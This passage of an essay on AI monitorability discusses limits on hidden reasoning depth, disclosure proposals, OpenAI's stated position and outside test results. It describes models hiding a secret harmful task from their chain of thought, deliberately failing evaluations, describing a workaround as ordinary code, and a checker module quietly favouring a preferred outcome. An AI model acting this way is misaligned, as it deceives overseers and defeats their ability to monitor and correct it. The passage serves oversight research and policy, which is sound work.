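Some modules can be less shallow than others. In the bus scaffold, the planner, researcher and writer could run on weaker models and the checker on a strong one, since the checker can only send a draft back. The most capable hidden reasoning would then be in the module with the least control over the recommendation. A strong checker with its own preference for Norvik could still let a slanted draft through.

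It is unclear how shallow the hidden computation must be. Roger once proposed that a system counts as relying mainly on text if it performs no more than 100,000 operations in a row without passing through words. By Roger's count, GPT-3 needs about 400 per token, so it could loop 250 times and still qualify. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, asked experts in circuit complexity about limits of this kind. They agreed that a limit on depth achieves much only if it is very low, and Irving called one in the hundreds "a fake bound". The five cups example shows how much a few rounds can do. Irving's objection is strong against treating today's depth as safe, but even a loose limit would exclude designs such as COCONUT.

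### Asking companies to report depth

A limit is useful only if someone outside a company knows how deep its models are. A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research asked AI companies, in *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), to report the opaque serial depth of all their near-frontier models every few months. The reports would include internal prototypes, because a company can abandon a design more easily before it has built a product on it. Companies would also say whether their agents exchange activations or share memories stored as activations. An outside evaluator could check the reports by interviewing staff and hearing from whistleblowers, without seeing the designs.

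Besides depth, Redwood Research wants companies to test whether a model can carry out a secret harmful task without revealing it in its chain of thought. Testers would first simply tell the model to avoid detection, then improve the prompt, and then retrain the model to hide better. Some retraining is needed in case the model is deliberately failing. Companies would also publish a policy on which designs they consider risky, what evidence would change their minds, and how they weigh performance against monitorability.

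The policy matters because a model's reported depth can reflect a setting that later changes. Greenblatt pointed out that Astra's low reported depth would be consistent with a "dial" that OpenAI could turn up with little or no retraining. It isn't clear that turning it up would be worthwhile. According to the literature survey in the essay on Astra's architecture, larger looped models have tended to use fewer loops, and the largest published one uses two. If leading models follow the same trend, companies would give up little by accepting a limit now.

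Disclosure alone prevents nothing, and it would mean companies sharing some trade secrets, which Redwood Research thinks the public interest justifies. An overseer would also have learned little from depth about some of Astra's problems, such as its habit of describing a workaround as ordinary code. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* therefore calls for measurements of the text instead. These cover how natural and how faithful the reasoning is, how often monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much reading the chain of thought helps them. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none discloses all four.

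### OpenAI's position since September

In *An Alien Mind*, published three days after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026) explains that OpenAI has tried not to train the chain of thought itself, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. He concedes that the company can rely less and less on monitoring the chain of thought. Models have become better at controlling their own reasoning, and more capable without writing any reasoning down. Their reasoning also now mixes with messages to people, tools and other AIs, and developers have to train many of those messages. In a scaffold, the text that passes between modules is therefore under more training pressure than the private reasoning behind it.

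Pachocki hopes to strengthen the chain of thought and combine it with monitors with direct access to a network's activations. He writes that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He does not specify in the essay the level of monitorability at which OpenAI would stop scaling. His earlier statement about Astra's depth also contains no commitment about later models.

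In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI calls preserving monitorability a core goal and says that developers also need ways to audit a model besides reading its chain of thought. OpenAI now monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools. Monitoring actions can catch a harmful step that does not appear in the written reasoning, but it cannot show why a module chose a step that looks legitimate.

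Commercial incentives, however, favor hidden reasoning. It saves computation and, Kahn reports, makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on a company's chains of thought. Kahn also describes a separate technique that saves computation by discarding much of the intermediate reasoning. TNW (2026) observed that the two sides of the argument over Astra had written about this problem together fourteen months earlier. Pachocki and Kokotajlo both co-wrote the paper by Korbak and colleagues.

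OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) complicates Pachocki's claim that the decline does not depend on architecture. It reports that models get better at reasoning without writing when they get better at predicting text, and after some architecture changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Measures of these two abilities are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but OpenAI concludes that its models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. If so, avoiding loops would slow the decline but not stop it.

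Outside tests suggest the same. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Loss of Oversight*, a report on how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. By December, AISI's tests of unreleased models indicated that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were already weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).
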